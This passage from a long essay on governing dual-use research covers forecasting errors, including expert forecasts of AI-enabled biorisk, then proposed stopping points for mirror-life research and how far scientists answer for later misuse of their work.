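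The mousepox result also complicates the verdict on Asilomar. One fear in the 1970s was that scientists might make microbes more harmful by adding genes to them. By 1995 that fear looked mistaken, but six years later researchers using the same general technology made a mouse virus that killed vaccinated mice. People may therefore dismiss a warning as a false alarm too early.

### Missed dangers, false alarms and wrong dates

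Forecasters can miss a capability, fear one that never comes, or foresee one but misjudge when it will arrive. The Australian researchers missed one when they planned their project. The scientists at Asilomar feared accidents that did not happen. Joliot and his colleagues accepted that a bomb might be possible but thought it was much further off than it was.

False alarms can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence when they published, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. The secrecy also made it harder to discover that the toxin was less of a threat than first reported. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original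 findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

Reviewers who judge research only by its intermediate steps will never restrict it because of an imaginary future weapon, but they will miss every danger that the steps don't reveal. Those who judge by eventual capabilities can miss dangers, raise false alarms, or misjudge when a capability will arrive, though they can limit the damage with a different remedy for each error. Reviewing a project again when its results arrive helps with missed dangers, while restrictions that lapse unless renewed reduce the harm from false alarms. Wrong dates are a problem for any rule that depends on how many years away a capability is, but a rule that takes effect when researchers reach a particular milestone avoids this, as long as someone has identified the right milestone.

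### Whether these cases are typical

People remember these cases because they were dramatic, so we can't use them to estimate how often forecasts succeed. If uranium had released too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, few people would remember Szilard's letter to Joliot. Historians have less reason to write about a scientist who warned of something that never happened, or a committee that correctly predicted that nothing notable would happen. Leaving out such cases could make forecasters look better or worse than they are, depending on which kind is more common.

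The figures on journal reviews that Rappert collected show how rarely reviewers flagged a paper, but not how often the reviewers were right. A fair test of foresight needs forecasts that people recorded before anyone knew the outcomes, and it must include the questions that turned out to be dull.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert did not expect this until after 2030, but testing by the institute and SecureBio found that a model had matched the team by April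 2025.

The experts were wrong by at least five years about a test score, an intermediate result. They may have been less wrong about the danger, since mid-2025 AI models gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Nobody can yet check the estimates of yearly risk, and a decade without an incident would be unsurprising under either estimate.

The other exercise was a 2022 tournament with 89 "superforecasters", who had unusually good records on earlier questions, and 80 experts, mostly in the risks under discussion. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares some of their forecasts with what happened. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per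 cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what occurred, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

In both exercises, forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Not all technology forecasts need the same correction, since the biologists of 1975 expected useful products too soon. The AI questions were also closely related, so one mistaken belief about the pace of progress could make several answers wrong. All of these questions named a possible event that someone had already thought of, so the exercises don't measure how often experts miss a danger like the one in the mousepox project.

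### How much foresight is enough

A forecast doesn't have to be probably right to justify a restriction. It has to be likely enough that the harm the restriction can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If *p* is the chance that the feared danger is real, a restriction is worthwhile when

*p* > cost of the restriction ÷ harm it would prevent if the danger is real.

When dangerous projects are rare, even skilled reviewers will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 projects would make a real contribution to a catastrophe, and that reviewers recognise eight of them and wrongly flag only 5 per cent of the others. They would still flag about 500 harmless projects, so only one flagged project in 63, or 1.6 per cent, would be dangerous.

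Suppose the bonding method from the invented case is one of the flagged projects. Letting only vetted laboratories see the details would delay some implants, and 80 people would die as a result, but it would prevent 8,000 deaths if the danger is real. This is better than free publication if *p* is above 1 per cent, so a reviewer with no other evidence should choose it. A permanent ban would lead to 2,000 deaths and prevent 10,000 if the danger is real, so it is better than free publication only if *p* is above 20 per cent. Compared with limited access, the ban would lead to another 1,920 deaths and prevent another 2,000 if the danger is real, so the reviewer should prefer it only if *p* is above 96 per cent.

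The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Szilard's plan was reasonable even though he was unsure of the danger. In a cable to the British physicist Patrick Blackett, Weisskopf described the chance of grave misuse as "remote but not negligible". That was a weak reason to stop research on fission, but Szilard proposed only to delay printing, and physicists would still have received credit and exchanged results. The delay still had a drawback for young physicists, who couldn't make their names by publishing, and Szilard suggested extra pay for them in proposals to the American government's uranium committee.

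The same calculation supports Joliot's main objection. An agreement that leaves out important laboratories prevents less harm, so a more certain forecast is needed to justify it. By the summer of 1940, Breit could get the cooperation of American journals, and he and his colleagues knew much more about which results mattered, so they could justify withholding particular papers for the length of a war. Justifying a permanent ban on the research in February 1939 would have required far more confidence than Szilard had, since he was still hoping that uranium would release too few neutrons for a chain reaction.

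## Mirror life and the search for places to stop

In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Nobody could yet make mirror bacteria, but the article argues that nobody should create them unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. It asks scientists to give up a goal, whereas in 1939 Szilard asked physicists to delay publishing some of their results.

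Many molecules in living things can take two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. For example, the building blocks of its proteins are left-handed, and those of its DNA are right-handed. Chemists can already make many of the opposite forms, called *mirror molecules*. *Mirror life*, which remains hypothetical, would consist entirely of mirror molecules and be able to reproduce.

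Immune systems, predators and most medicines work by fitting molecules of the usual handedness, so a mirror bacterium might escape much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment.

Single mirror molecules can't reproduce. They tend to last longer in the body than ordinary ones and to provoke milder immune reactions, so drug developers are interested in them. *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". The field therefore includes useful, fairly safe steps that could eventually lead to catastrophe.

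The scientists who signed the article judged the research by its eventual capability, without an accident or outbreak as evidence. Some were giving up their own project. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute began working towards a mirror cell around 2018. They explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they changed their minds when they learned how deadly mirror bacteria might be in the wild. They add that very few laboratories want to create mirror life, and that they know of no benefit that only mirror life could provide.

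If they are right, we would give up little by never making mirror bacteria and might prevent an enormous harm, so even a small chance that the danger is real would justify the ban. It was also a convenient time to ask for one, because hardly anyone's career depended on finishing a mirror cell. Joliot's group in 1939, by contrast, had rivals to beat and funding to protect.

Adamala considers the outcome a lucky success for self-regulation and doesn't credit the timing to good oversight. In a letter in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published by *Issues in Science and Technology*, she recalls that she was working on one part of the problem and was not equipped to consider what it meant for ecology or medicine. She joined the early discussions of the danger only because she also happened to work on biosafety.

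### What the call left open

Five scholars had been discussing the ethics of mirror molecules for several years when the *Science* article appeared. John Evans studies the social ethics of biotechnology, Craig Callender is a philosopher of science, and Gregory Kaebnick is a bioethicist. Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs are synthetic biologists who had signed the article. All five agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria. But Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* that the article gave little guidance on which precursor research was acceptable.

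They say it could be read as allowing all precursor research until making a mirror bacterium was almost trivial, or as forbidding anything that could someday help make one. Under the first reading, each project is judged by its own step until hardly any steps are left. The second would stifle much of biochemistry because, as they put it, all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge.

The signatories had commented on both ends of the range. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a September 2025 workshop, reports that James Smith said the article had recommended continuing applied work on mirror molecules and work on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness. Smith works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit whose advisory committee consists of eleven of the signatories. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (Lean, Vincent and colleagues, 2026)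 reports that the signatories also wanted to monitor some precursor materials and prevent anyone from producing complete mirror genomes. The gap is therefore narrower than the two readings imply, but it still includes the research whose status is hardest to decide.

The main recommendation, as quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Reconsidering "Mirror Life"*, is that "research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria" should not be permitted, so it depends on what researchers intend. Suppose two laboratories make the same mirror molecule, one for a drug and the other as part of a plan to build a mirror cell. Only the second would break the rule, though anyone who wanted a mirror cell could learn just as much from the first. Researchers can also change how they describe their goals, as Fouchier did when he called his bird flu work fundamental in one setting and practical in another.

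### Slopes and barriers

Evans and colleagues picture the research as a slope, with ordinary biochemistry at the top and the release of mirror bacteria at the bottom. The slope is slippery if reaching one point more or less guarantees reaching the next. They propose placing barriers, or *stopping points*, along it. Each is a clearly recognisable milestone, agreed in advance. Research above it may go ahead and research below it may not. When scientists reach a stopping point, they pause until someone has reassessed the risks and benefits, and they and the public reconsider whether the barrier is still in the right place.

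Research can become a slippery slope because the next step becomes technically easy or because people want to continue. Barriers work only against the second cause, since rules can get scientists to stop but can't make the next experiment harder.

Evans and colleagues think a barrier is weak if people can't tell which side of it they are on. Their example is a proposal to allow inherited changes to human genes only for "serious" disease. Everyone agrees that sickle cell disease is serious, but people disagree about deafness or extreme shortness, so researchers could move from one condition to the next without clearly crossing a line. A barrier is also weak if it has no moral weight. If scientists could measure animal intelligence on a continuous scale, they could draw a precise line for mixing animal and human cells in embryos, but nobody could justify stopping at rats instead of pigs.

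Evans and colleagues use the line between somatic and germline editing as an example of a strong barrier. Somatic editing changes the body cells of an existing patient, while germline editing makes changes that descendants inherit. People without scientific training can understand the difference and why it matters, and it is obvious when someone has crossed the line. Most European countries have written the line into law. Evans and colleagues say it has held for 50 years and allowed researchers to develop somatic treatments for sickle cell disease.

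The last ten years of that history are less reassuring. The organisers of a 2015 international summit on gene editing advised against going ahead with inherited changes until there was a "societal consensus", which they never defined. In 2017 a National Academies committee proposed permitting trials for serious disease or disability under strict oversight. So when experts considered letting research past the strong barrier, the next barrier they suggested depended on the word "serious".

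In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui implanted edited embryos in women. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Yet the organisers of the second summit, held in Hong Kong just after the news broke, said that the risks were still too great to permit trials, but that progress suggested it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them (quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

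The line against human germline editing does seem to have restrained nearly everyone, and its clarity made He Jiankui's violation impossible to explain away. His violation was grave for the children involved, but it didn't endanger everyone else. If even one person created a mirror organism, the harm might be impossible to reverse.

### What each phase can teach

Evans and colleagues take another model, which they summarise as "look before you leap", from research on gene drives. Gene drives make an engineered change pass to descendants so reliably that it can spread through a wild population, and scientists hope to use them against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In 2016 a National Academies committee proposed dividing the research into phases, from contained trials to field trials to monitoring after release, with a reassessment and the option of stopping at each phase.

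This works well if each phase provides evidence about the next. A contained trial shows something about how the mosquitoes will behave outdoors, and researchers can build in ways to stop or reverse a gene drive. With mirror bacteria, the most informative experiment would be to create them, which nearly everybody wants to prevent. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* quotes the notes of a UK government meeting in January 2025: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being".

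Indirect research can fill part of the gap. *Microbial Primer* advises against direct experiments on mirror bacteria but describes other ways to study the risk, such as examining which natural defences depend on handedness. The results could make the fears more or less plausible, but it's less clear that they could ever provide the compelling evidence that the *Science* signatories require, so the signatories' conditional ban may be permanent in practice.

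### Five candidate barriers

Evans and colleagues suggest five possible barriers for mirror life. Two concern the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. The table gives the main considerations for and against each.

| Research would stop before anyone | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Earliest place to pause | Would block useful research unrelated to mirror life |
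| Makes a mirror ribosome | Unmistakable when crossed, and affects less ordinary biology | Would block a promising way to make mirror drugs |
| Encloses mirror machinery in a wall or membrane | Unmistakable, and there is no cell without an enclosure | Close to the bottom, so further progress might be hard to stop |
| Makes a mirror cell that can reproduce in the laboratory | Clear to scientists and the public | Few scientists would have reason to come this far and then stop |
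| Makes a mirror cell that can live outside the laboratory | Would keep the cell dependent on controlled conditions | The organism would already exist |

They present the list to start discussion and do not argue for any one item. But they say the mirror ribosome "could serve as the prohibited step for now", because the next barrier they can see is much closer to a mirror cell.

All five barriers depend on scientists being able to tell what they have made. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, warns that synthetic cells form a continuum, from assemblies that cannot reproduce to entities with their own genomes, which is a problem for rules based on fixed categories. Reviewers might disagree about whether making a partly working mirror ribosome, or one with only some mirror parts, crosses the line. They could reduce this problem by agreeing on a definition before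 anyone has an interest in a particular answer.

Lean and colleagues would rely less on single lines. They arrange engineered genetic material in five stages, from current mRNA medicines to mirror life, according to how well it escapes the natural systems that would detect it or break it down. Medicines benefit from a little of this property, and mirror life would have an extreme degree of it. Because the risk may grow gradually, they fear that no single product will worry a regulator until the research has crossed a dangerous threshold. They propose monitoring whole research programmes for how well their material persists, evades detection and replicates, and holding a review as any of these abilities advances.

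This is close to what Rappert wanted for lines of research, and it could catch a danger that built up between two barriers. But it has the same weakness as the "serious disease" test, since persistence is a matter of degree and somebody has to decide how much is too much. Replication, which Lean and colleagues treat as a threshold, would make a clearer barrier than the other two properties.

### The mirror ribosome as a red line

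Much of the debate is about the second barrier. At the National Academies workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that creating a mirror ribosome might be a red line. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists already regard it as a line that nobody should cross. One argument for drawing the line there is that it would allow most current work on mirror molecules to continue but stop research well before it produced a living mirror cell.

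How much work would remain between a mirror ribosome and mirror life is in dispute. Joel Schneider, a chemist on the workshop's closing panel, asked how easily one would lead to the other and noted that significant hurdles might remain. If they do, a barrier at the ribosome is earlier than it needs to be, and patients would lose drugs for little gain in safety. If little work remains, it may be the last barrier at which a mistake is still easy to correct.

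Ting Zhu, who leads a laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou, argues against early limits on basic research of this kind. Zhu accepts that nobody should create molecules or organisms that endanger people or the environment, whatever their handedness. But in his view a mirror organism is far beyond present-day science, while mirror molecules already promise better medicines, sensors and ways to store information. A mirror ribosome would probably make the search for drugs much faster.

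He compares a ban now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity, or molecular cloning long before it produced insulin. The cloning example only partly supports him. Scientists paused some of that research in 1974, when nobody had evidence of harm, then resumed it under rules that they later relaxed, and cloning still produced insulin. His comparison is a good argument against a permanent ban on precursors, but a weaker one against a pause that ends in a review.

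Zhu also argues that if a possibility this remote justifies a moratorium on basic research, then so do many other dangers in biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science. The reply would have to be that mirror life is different in kind, as a physical scientist at RAND argues in one of the letters in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*. The scientist writes that in other fields society can limit the damage when someone breaks the rules, but that a single failure with mirror life could literally be the end of the world. This answers Zhu if the worst forecasts are plausible, which he doubts.

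Zhu proposes updating the rules as knowledge grows and treating the first self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness as a key checkpoint. He expects a mirror version to be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to act. In the meantime, researchers could learn more about mirror molecules and perhaps develop ways to detect or destroy mirror organisms.

Zhu's checkpoint is as easy to recognise as a mirror ribosome, but it depends more on a forecast. If the second achievement followed the first sooner than he expects, governments would have less time to write and enforce rules. Few people know the difficulties better than Zhu, whose laboratory has spent years trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome, but he also has an obvious interest in continuing that work.

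### Disagreement at the workshop

The National Academies held their workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 September 2025, at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The proceedings record individual views, and the participants reached no consensus. Philip Dawson thought mirror molecules offered large benefits and few risks. Smith wanted unambiguous technical milestones as stopping points, to give people time to weigh the evidence. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk, and Nicholas Adams suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from ever making a self-replicating mirror organism.

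Karl Thompson pointed out that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing. James Wagstaff wanted a research agenda to reduce the disagreement among experts. Both points are reasonable, but they don't settle what laboratories should do while the research is going on. Scientists will still disagree about whether to continue precursor work in the meantime, because some think limits are premature and others fear the worst.

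Michael Imperiale, who had served on the American advisory board during the bird flu dispute, proposed three questions for judging risky experiments: whether the experiment addresses a problem whose solution would clearly benefit humanity, whether a less risky approach could answer the same question, and whether the work can be done safely and securely. Gerald Epstein of RAND replied that these questions were not enough if there was a credible risk of ending multicellular life on Earth. Imperiale agreed that no benefit could outweigh a clearly catastrophic, life-ending risk, and said he had meant his questions for the whole range of mirror research.

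Their exchange shows why the size of the harm can't decide where to stop research. Every step towards mirror life leads towards the same catastrophe, so if the size of that catastrophe alone justified stopping work on a mirror ribosome, it would also justify stopping ordinary biochemistry. The steps differ in how much stopping there lowers the chance of catastrophe and how much useful work it prevents.

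The bioethicist Alta Charo drew lessons from earlier bans. Some of the first laws against human cloning, in the 1990s, defined cloning so poorly that they also covered laboratory work that worried nobody. Some bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s included embryos by mistake. She also thought the organisers of the 2015 gene-editing summit had effectively called for a ban, because their moratorium had no criteria for ending it.

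By that standard, reviewers who set a stopping point should know in advance what evidence would lead them to move it later or earlier in the research. For a mirror ribosome, they might ask for better evidence about how much work would remain before anyone could make a mirror cell. For a mirror cell, the notes of the UK meeting suggest that no safe experiment could supply much of the evidence, so it would be more honest to call that stopping point a prohibition.

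### The rules so far

In July 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee released a draft report recommending a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. As Charo noted, UNESCO has no way to enforce a moratorium. An article in Think Global Health argues that scientists' self-restraint is not enough and that governments need to turn it into lasting policy.

The United States took a step in that direction on 20 July 2026, when its new policy on dangerous pathogen research barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The provision is a six-word footnote that doesn't mention precursors. A laboratory that "seeks" to make a mirror organism can't receive federal money, but one that makes a mirror ribosome to discover drugs would probably say it isn't seeking to make an organism. The policy thus restricts funding for work near the final step but not for the earlier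 steps.

The policy also has limited reach. U.S. government officials acknowledge in another footnote that stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law. The policy only strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures. A privately funded company could therefore try to make a mirror cell without breaching the ban on federal funding, though this might hurt its chances of getting federal money or contracts later.

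Eleven days after the policy appeared, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argued that the usual practice of watching a technology develop and managing harms as they arise does not apply to mirror life. Once a viable mirror organism exists, the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly, so RAND's researchers regard prevention as the only reliable defence. They expect the decisive knowledge to arrive along with the danger. Zhu also wants to prevent harmful organisms but takes nearly the opposite position, preferring to wait for better knowledge before writing the rules.

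RAND followed this in November with *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), whose summary states that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next ten to 30 years. This does not independently confirm earlier forecasts. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that Smith gave a Japanese symposium the same range when he described the 2024 assessment, and Matthew Nicotra is an author of both the *Science* article and the RAND guide. The range is also wide enough to support both people who want rules now and people who think there is plenty of time, but a barrier at a milestone applies whether somebody reaches it in 2036 or 2056.

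### Whether a stopping point settles the choice

To decide where a barrier belongs, people have to judge by the eventual capability, asking what lies beyond the barrier and how quickly somebody could get there. Reviewers can then judge projects that stop short of it by their own steps, without considering a possible catastrophe each time a chemist wants to make a small mirror molecule. At the barrier, reviewers face the original question again. A committee considering a mirror ribosome would have to weigh a useful, fairly harmless object against what it might lead to, much as the two reviewers did with the bonding method.

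So the choice moves to a few moments that everyone knows about in advance, which is better than making it for every paper or never making it at all. A fixed barrier also works like a limit on total risk. In the hypothetical series of 156 small papers, the board approved each one because it added so little to the last. Nobody can argue that about the first mirror ribosome, because there is no earlier one to compare it with.

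A stopping point also changes what happens when people can't agree. Charo described a tradition in the United States of allowing a new technology until somebody justifies forbidding it, whereas Europeans are more inclined to assess all the risks before going ahead. With a stopping point, a country can take the American approach to earlier research and the European approach from that point on, where research doesn't proceed while reviewers are deadlocked.

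GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports a similar preference from Gérard Escher, an adviser to that Geneva foundation, who argued for clear, narrow red lines over global frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. Narrow lines are easier to agree on and obey, but also easier to work around, because a group can make everything except the forbidden item and still leave less work for somebody else who wants to make it.

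The RAND scientist's main objection to Evans and colleagues is that their barriers would guide legitimate researchers, but anyone who wanted to cause a catastrophe would ignore them. Such people can't at present do the extensive and expensive foundational research themselves, and the scientist argues that the way to stop them "is to not do their work for them". The scientist therefore calls for a *firebreak*, which means stopping permitted research so far short of a mirror organism that nobody could close the gap without help from legitimate science. The scientist accepts that this might sacrifice useful discoveries.

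A firebreak requires reviewers to judge by capability more strictly than a pause does. During a pause, they can wait to see what the next step offers, but to set a firebreak they must estimate what a determined outsider could do with everything already published. They must also keep updating that estimate, because the remaining gap may shrink even if the firebreak doesn't move. The UN advisory board warns in its brief that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would increase the number of people able to attempt it. A firebreak that was far enough from mirror life in 2026 might have to be moved to an earlier research step by 2040.

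### Investment pushes the other way

By 2040, moving a barrier up might be very hard. Evans and colleagues mention this problem at the third barrier, where they fear that scientists or companies already invested in going further would make mirror cells difficult to stop, but it could arise at any of the others. Suppose a company spends ten years and a great deal of money on mirror drugs, and a mirror ribosome would halve its costs. When the review comes, the company's employees, patients and shareholders would benefit from approval, while the people who would benefit from a refusal are the rest of the public, most of whom don't know what a ribosome is.

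Suppose three barriers stand between researchers and a dangerous organism, and at each one reviewers have a 0.1 chance of approving work they should have stopped. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three barriers fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But if the money and careers committed after each approval raise the chance of failure to 0.3 at the second barrier and 0.6 at the third, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.018, or 18 times as high.

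On the same figures, the earliest barrier matters more when the later two are weaker. Giving it up raises the chance of disaster from 0.001 to 0.01 if the later two are sound, but from 0.018 to 0.18 if investment has weakened them. Anyone who proposes to let the field go a little further and decide later should therefore have some reason to think that the later decision will be as free as the present one.

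Investors also respond to the rules they expect. Charo observed that requiring approval before a product reaches the market strongly affects who receives investment, because it changes how soon and how much the investment pays. People may avoid building a business that depends on crossing a barrier if they expect the barrier to last. Describing the crossing as prohibited "for now" encourages some of them to bet that the rule will change, and then to lobby for the change.

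Evans and colleagues want barriers that people can revise because early judgements are often wrong, and the scientists at Asilomar called their rules interim for the same reason. But a barrier that is easy to revise is also easier to shift toward riskier work under pressure. Reviewers can limit the pressure by publishing the criteria for moving a barrier before anyone has much to gain from moving it, and by requiring evidence about safety rather than demand. Funders can help by announcing early that they won't pay for the forbidden step, as the *Science* signatories asked, since a laboratory that never expected the money loses less if it is refused.

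## Whether researchers answer for what others build on their work

Kate Adamala and John Glass gave up their work towards a mirror cell before any rule required them to. Funders and reviewers can set barriers, but scientists decide what to attempt, and many of their results fall outside every existing rule. If somebody later uses such a result to cause a catastrophe, people will disagree about how far the scientist who produced it is responsible.

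Answering for an outcome means owing other people an explanation of one's part in it, whether or not one is guilty. A driver who hits a child, for example, has to explain how fast she was going, even if it turns out that nobody could have stopped in time.

The argument for holding researchers responsible has three premises:

1. The result makes a grave harm more likely.
2. The researcher could have foreseen this.
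3. The researcher could have acted otherwise at a reasonable cost.

If all three are true, the researcher bears some responsibility for the harm, even though somebody else commits it.

### Testing the premises

As it stands, the first premise is too easy to satisfy. A chemistry textbook makes poisoning slightly more likely, and nobody blames its author. The increase has to be large enough to matter. It also has to be a net increase, because a result that helps attackers may help defenders more. The premise is doubtful for the invented bonding method while the other three advances are far off, and it becomes more plausible as they get closer.

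The second premise doesn't require a researcher to predict who will misuse a result or when. Douglas thinks rules of thumb would often be enough, such as treating research with obvious military uses as more likely to be used in war. He also suggests that a specialist agency could advise scientists on likely uses, so that they would only have to predict what their work might find and decide whether to trust the advice. A researcher who never asked anyone has little excuse for not knowing about a use that a colleague would have quickly pointed out.

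But some ignorance is not the researcher's fault. In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) point out that the danger of the Australian mousepox paper depended partly on how likely terrorists were to obtain smallpox. Specific information about that was classified, so the researchers and editors could judge the biology but not the security risk.

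The third premise depends on what else the researcher could have done, and stopping is rarely the only alternative. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (2025) asks scientists to consider whether a different approach could bring similar benefits at less risk, as Kawaoka's less virulent flu strains may have done. Changing course is also harder for some researchers than for others. A professor with a permanent post can drop a project, but a doctoral student whose visa depends on finishing it may not be able to. The professor may therefore be more responsible for a result than the student who did most of the experiments.

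### When somebody else chooses to do harm

Some people accept all three premises but reject the conclusion because of *intervening agency*, meaning that another person's free choice comes between the research and the harm. They argue that the attacker's choice relieves the researcher of responsibility. The attacker certainly bears most of the blame. As Douglas notes in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, the researcher would be at most an accomplice.

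Accomplices can do wrong even when someone else freely chooses to commit the harm. Suppose a caretaker gives a tenant's spare key to her violent former husband, who has said he wants to attack her. Only the husband attacks her, but the caretaker has also done wrong. Douglas makes a similar point about companies that sell weapons, or cleaning chemicals that criminals can turn into illegal drugs. Most people expect these companies to consider who is buying. Arms manufacturers reply that they neither intend the misuse nor commit it. Douglas thinks this may weaken their duty but doesn't remove it.

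The philosopher Seumas Miller describes a "no means to harm" principle, which says that people should not foreseeably provide others with the means to do great harm intentionally. The principle assumes that the others would do the harm if they had the chance. It has exceptions, such as governments giving guns to the police.

Good intentions don't settle whether researchers are responsible for the misuse of their work. The doctrine of double effect, which grew out of Thomas Aquinas's account of killing in self-defence, can permit a harm that someone foresees but doesn't intend, provided that the harm isn't the means to the good effect and the good effect is important enough to compensate for it. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke warns that dual-use research is not a typical case, because the doctrine usually deals with harms that are direct and nearly certain, whereas misuse is uncertain and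 depends on somebody else. Even so, the doctrine doesn't excuse everyone who means well, because its fuller versions require people to avoid the harm if they can get the good effect without it.

### How far responsibility reaches

The caretaker's case is easy because only one person stands between the key and the attack. If a shop assistant had instead copied the key for the husband without knowing why he wanted it, she would have contributed just as much but done nothing wrong. The inventor of the key-cutting machine contributed to every burglary with a copied key, but could have prevented them only by leaving everyone else without copies. The number of people in between matters only indirectly. Responsibility decreases from the caretaker to the inventor because of what each of them knew, what harm they could have prevented, and what would have been lost by preventing it.

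Three other research teams and an attacker would have to act before the bonding method led to the weapon. The three teams would be acting innocently, so their choices don't relieve the bonding team of responsibility in the way a crime might. Their involvement does make the outcome harder to foresee, and it gives other people chances to stop it. If the bonding team knows that the missing advances are due next year and that a group wants the weapon, it can't excuse itself by pointing to the people in between. If nobody can say what the missing advances would even look like, the team bears little responsibility. That may change after publication, because when the third advance appears, the team may be the first to notice what the combined results make possible, and it can easily warn somebody.

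A reviewer could recognise the attacker's greater guilt by giving less weight to harms that other people commit. Douglas's chapter describes how to fit such weights into a calculation of expected harms and benefits. Suppose a paper adds a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths. If deliberate harms by others count for half, the weighted total is 500. The discount would change the verdict if the paper were expected to save 700 lives, but not if it were expected to save ten.

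If other people's later choices cancel researchers' responsibility for harm, they would seem to cancel credit for benefits too. The bond helps nobody until manufacturers, regulators and surgeons have all chosen to use it, so the researcher would get no credit for the implants. One can reply that only wrongful choices cancel responsibility, but that mainly explains why the attacker deserves the blame, not why the researcher had no need to think about attackers.

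### "If I don't, someone else will"

A researcher may instead deny the first premise by arguing that a rival would have produced the same result. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover observes that a hired killer could make the same excuse.

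This shows that the excuse would justify too much, but not where it goes wrong. Glover responds by pointing to consequences that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who turns down the job can do something useful instead, while the rival who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it allows the scientist to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

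Refusals can also encourage further refusals, which Glover calls a spiral. The year-long pause in bird flu experiments may have worked partly this way. Douglas points out that any of the scientists could have left the pause at any time, so each one's decision to stay helped delay the research. He adds that even a brief delay may grow, because later discoveries build on earlier ones.

Glover admits that such effects don't always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might influence nobody by refusing. Some people would refuse anyway, on what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover doubts this principle because he thinks avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing can be self-indulgent when other people suffer as a result. He also suspects that we admire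 the character of people who refuse and then wrongly conclude that refusing was right.

The excuse that someone else would have done the same is stronger for an unknown researcher in a crowded field than for a leading one with few rivals. But researchers may misjudge how crowded their field is, as Joliot's group did in 1939.

### Contributions too small to notice

The argument that "someone else will do it" differs from the claim that one contribution is too small to matter. Glover tests the second claim by imagining a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's meal. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so they change their method. Each bowl contains 100 beans, and each bandit now takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a difference that any villager can notice, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

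Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, even if the fraction is too small to perceive. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It doesn't apply to all-or-nothing outcomes such as elections, where an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing.

Dual-use research has features of both elections and harms that accumulate gradually. A weapon that needs four advances doesn't work with three, so it resembles an election. But the first laboratory doesn't know whether the others will succeed, and Glover notes that a person has more reason to vote when the result is in doubt. The laboratory adds to the risk of a weapon, and risk is a matter of degree. If the other advances never arrive, the first advance will have harmed nobody. Glover accepts a similar conclusion for tiny harms that never add up to a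 noticeable one. He sees no paradox in this, because the harm an act does can depend on what other people do.

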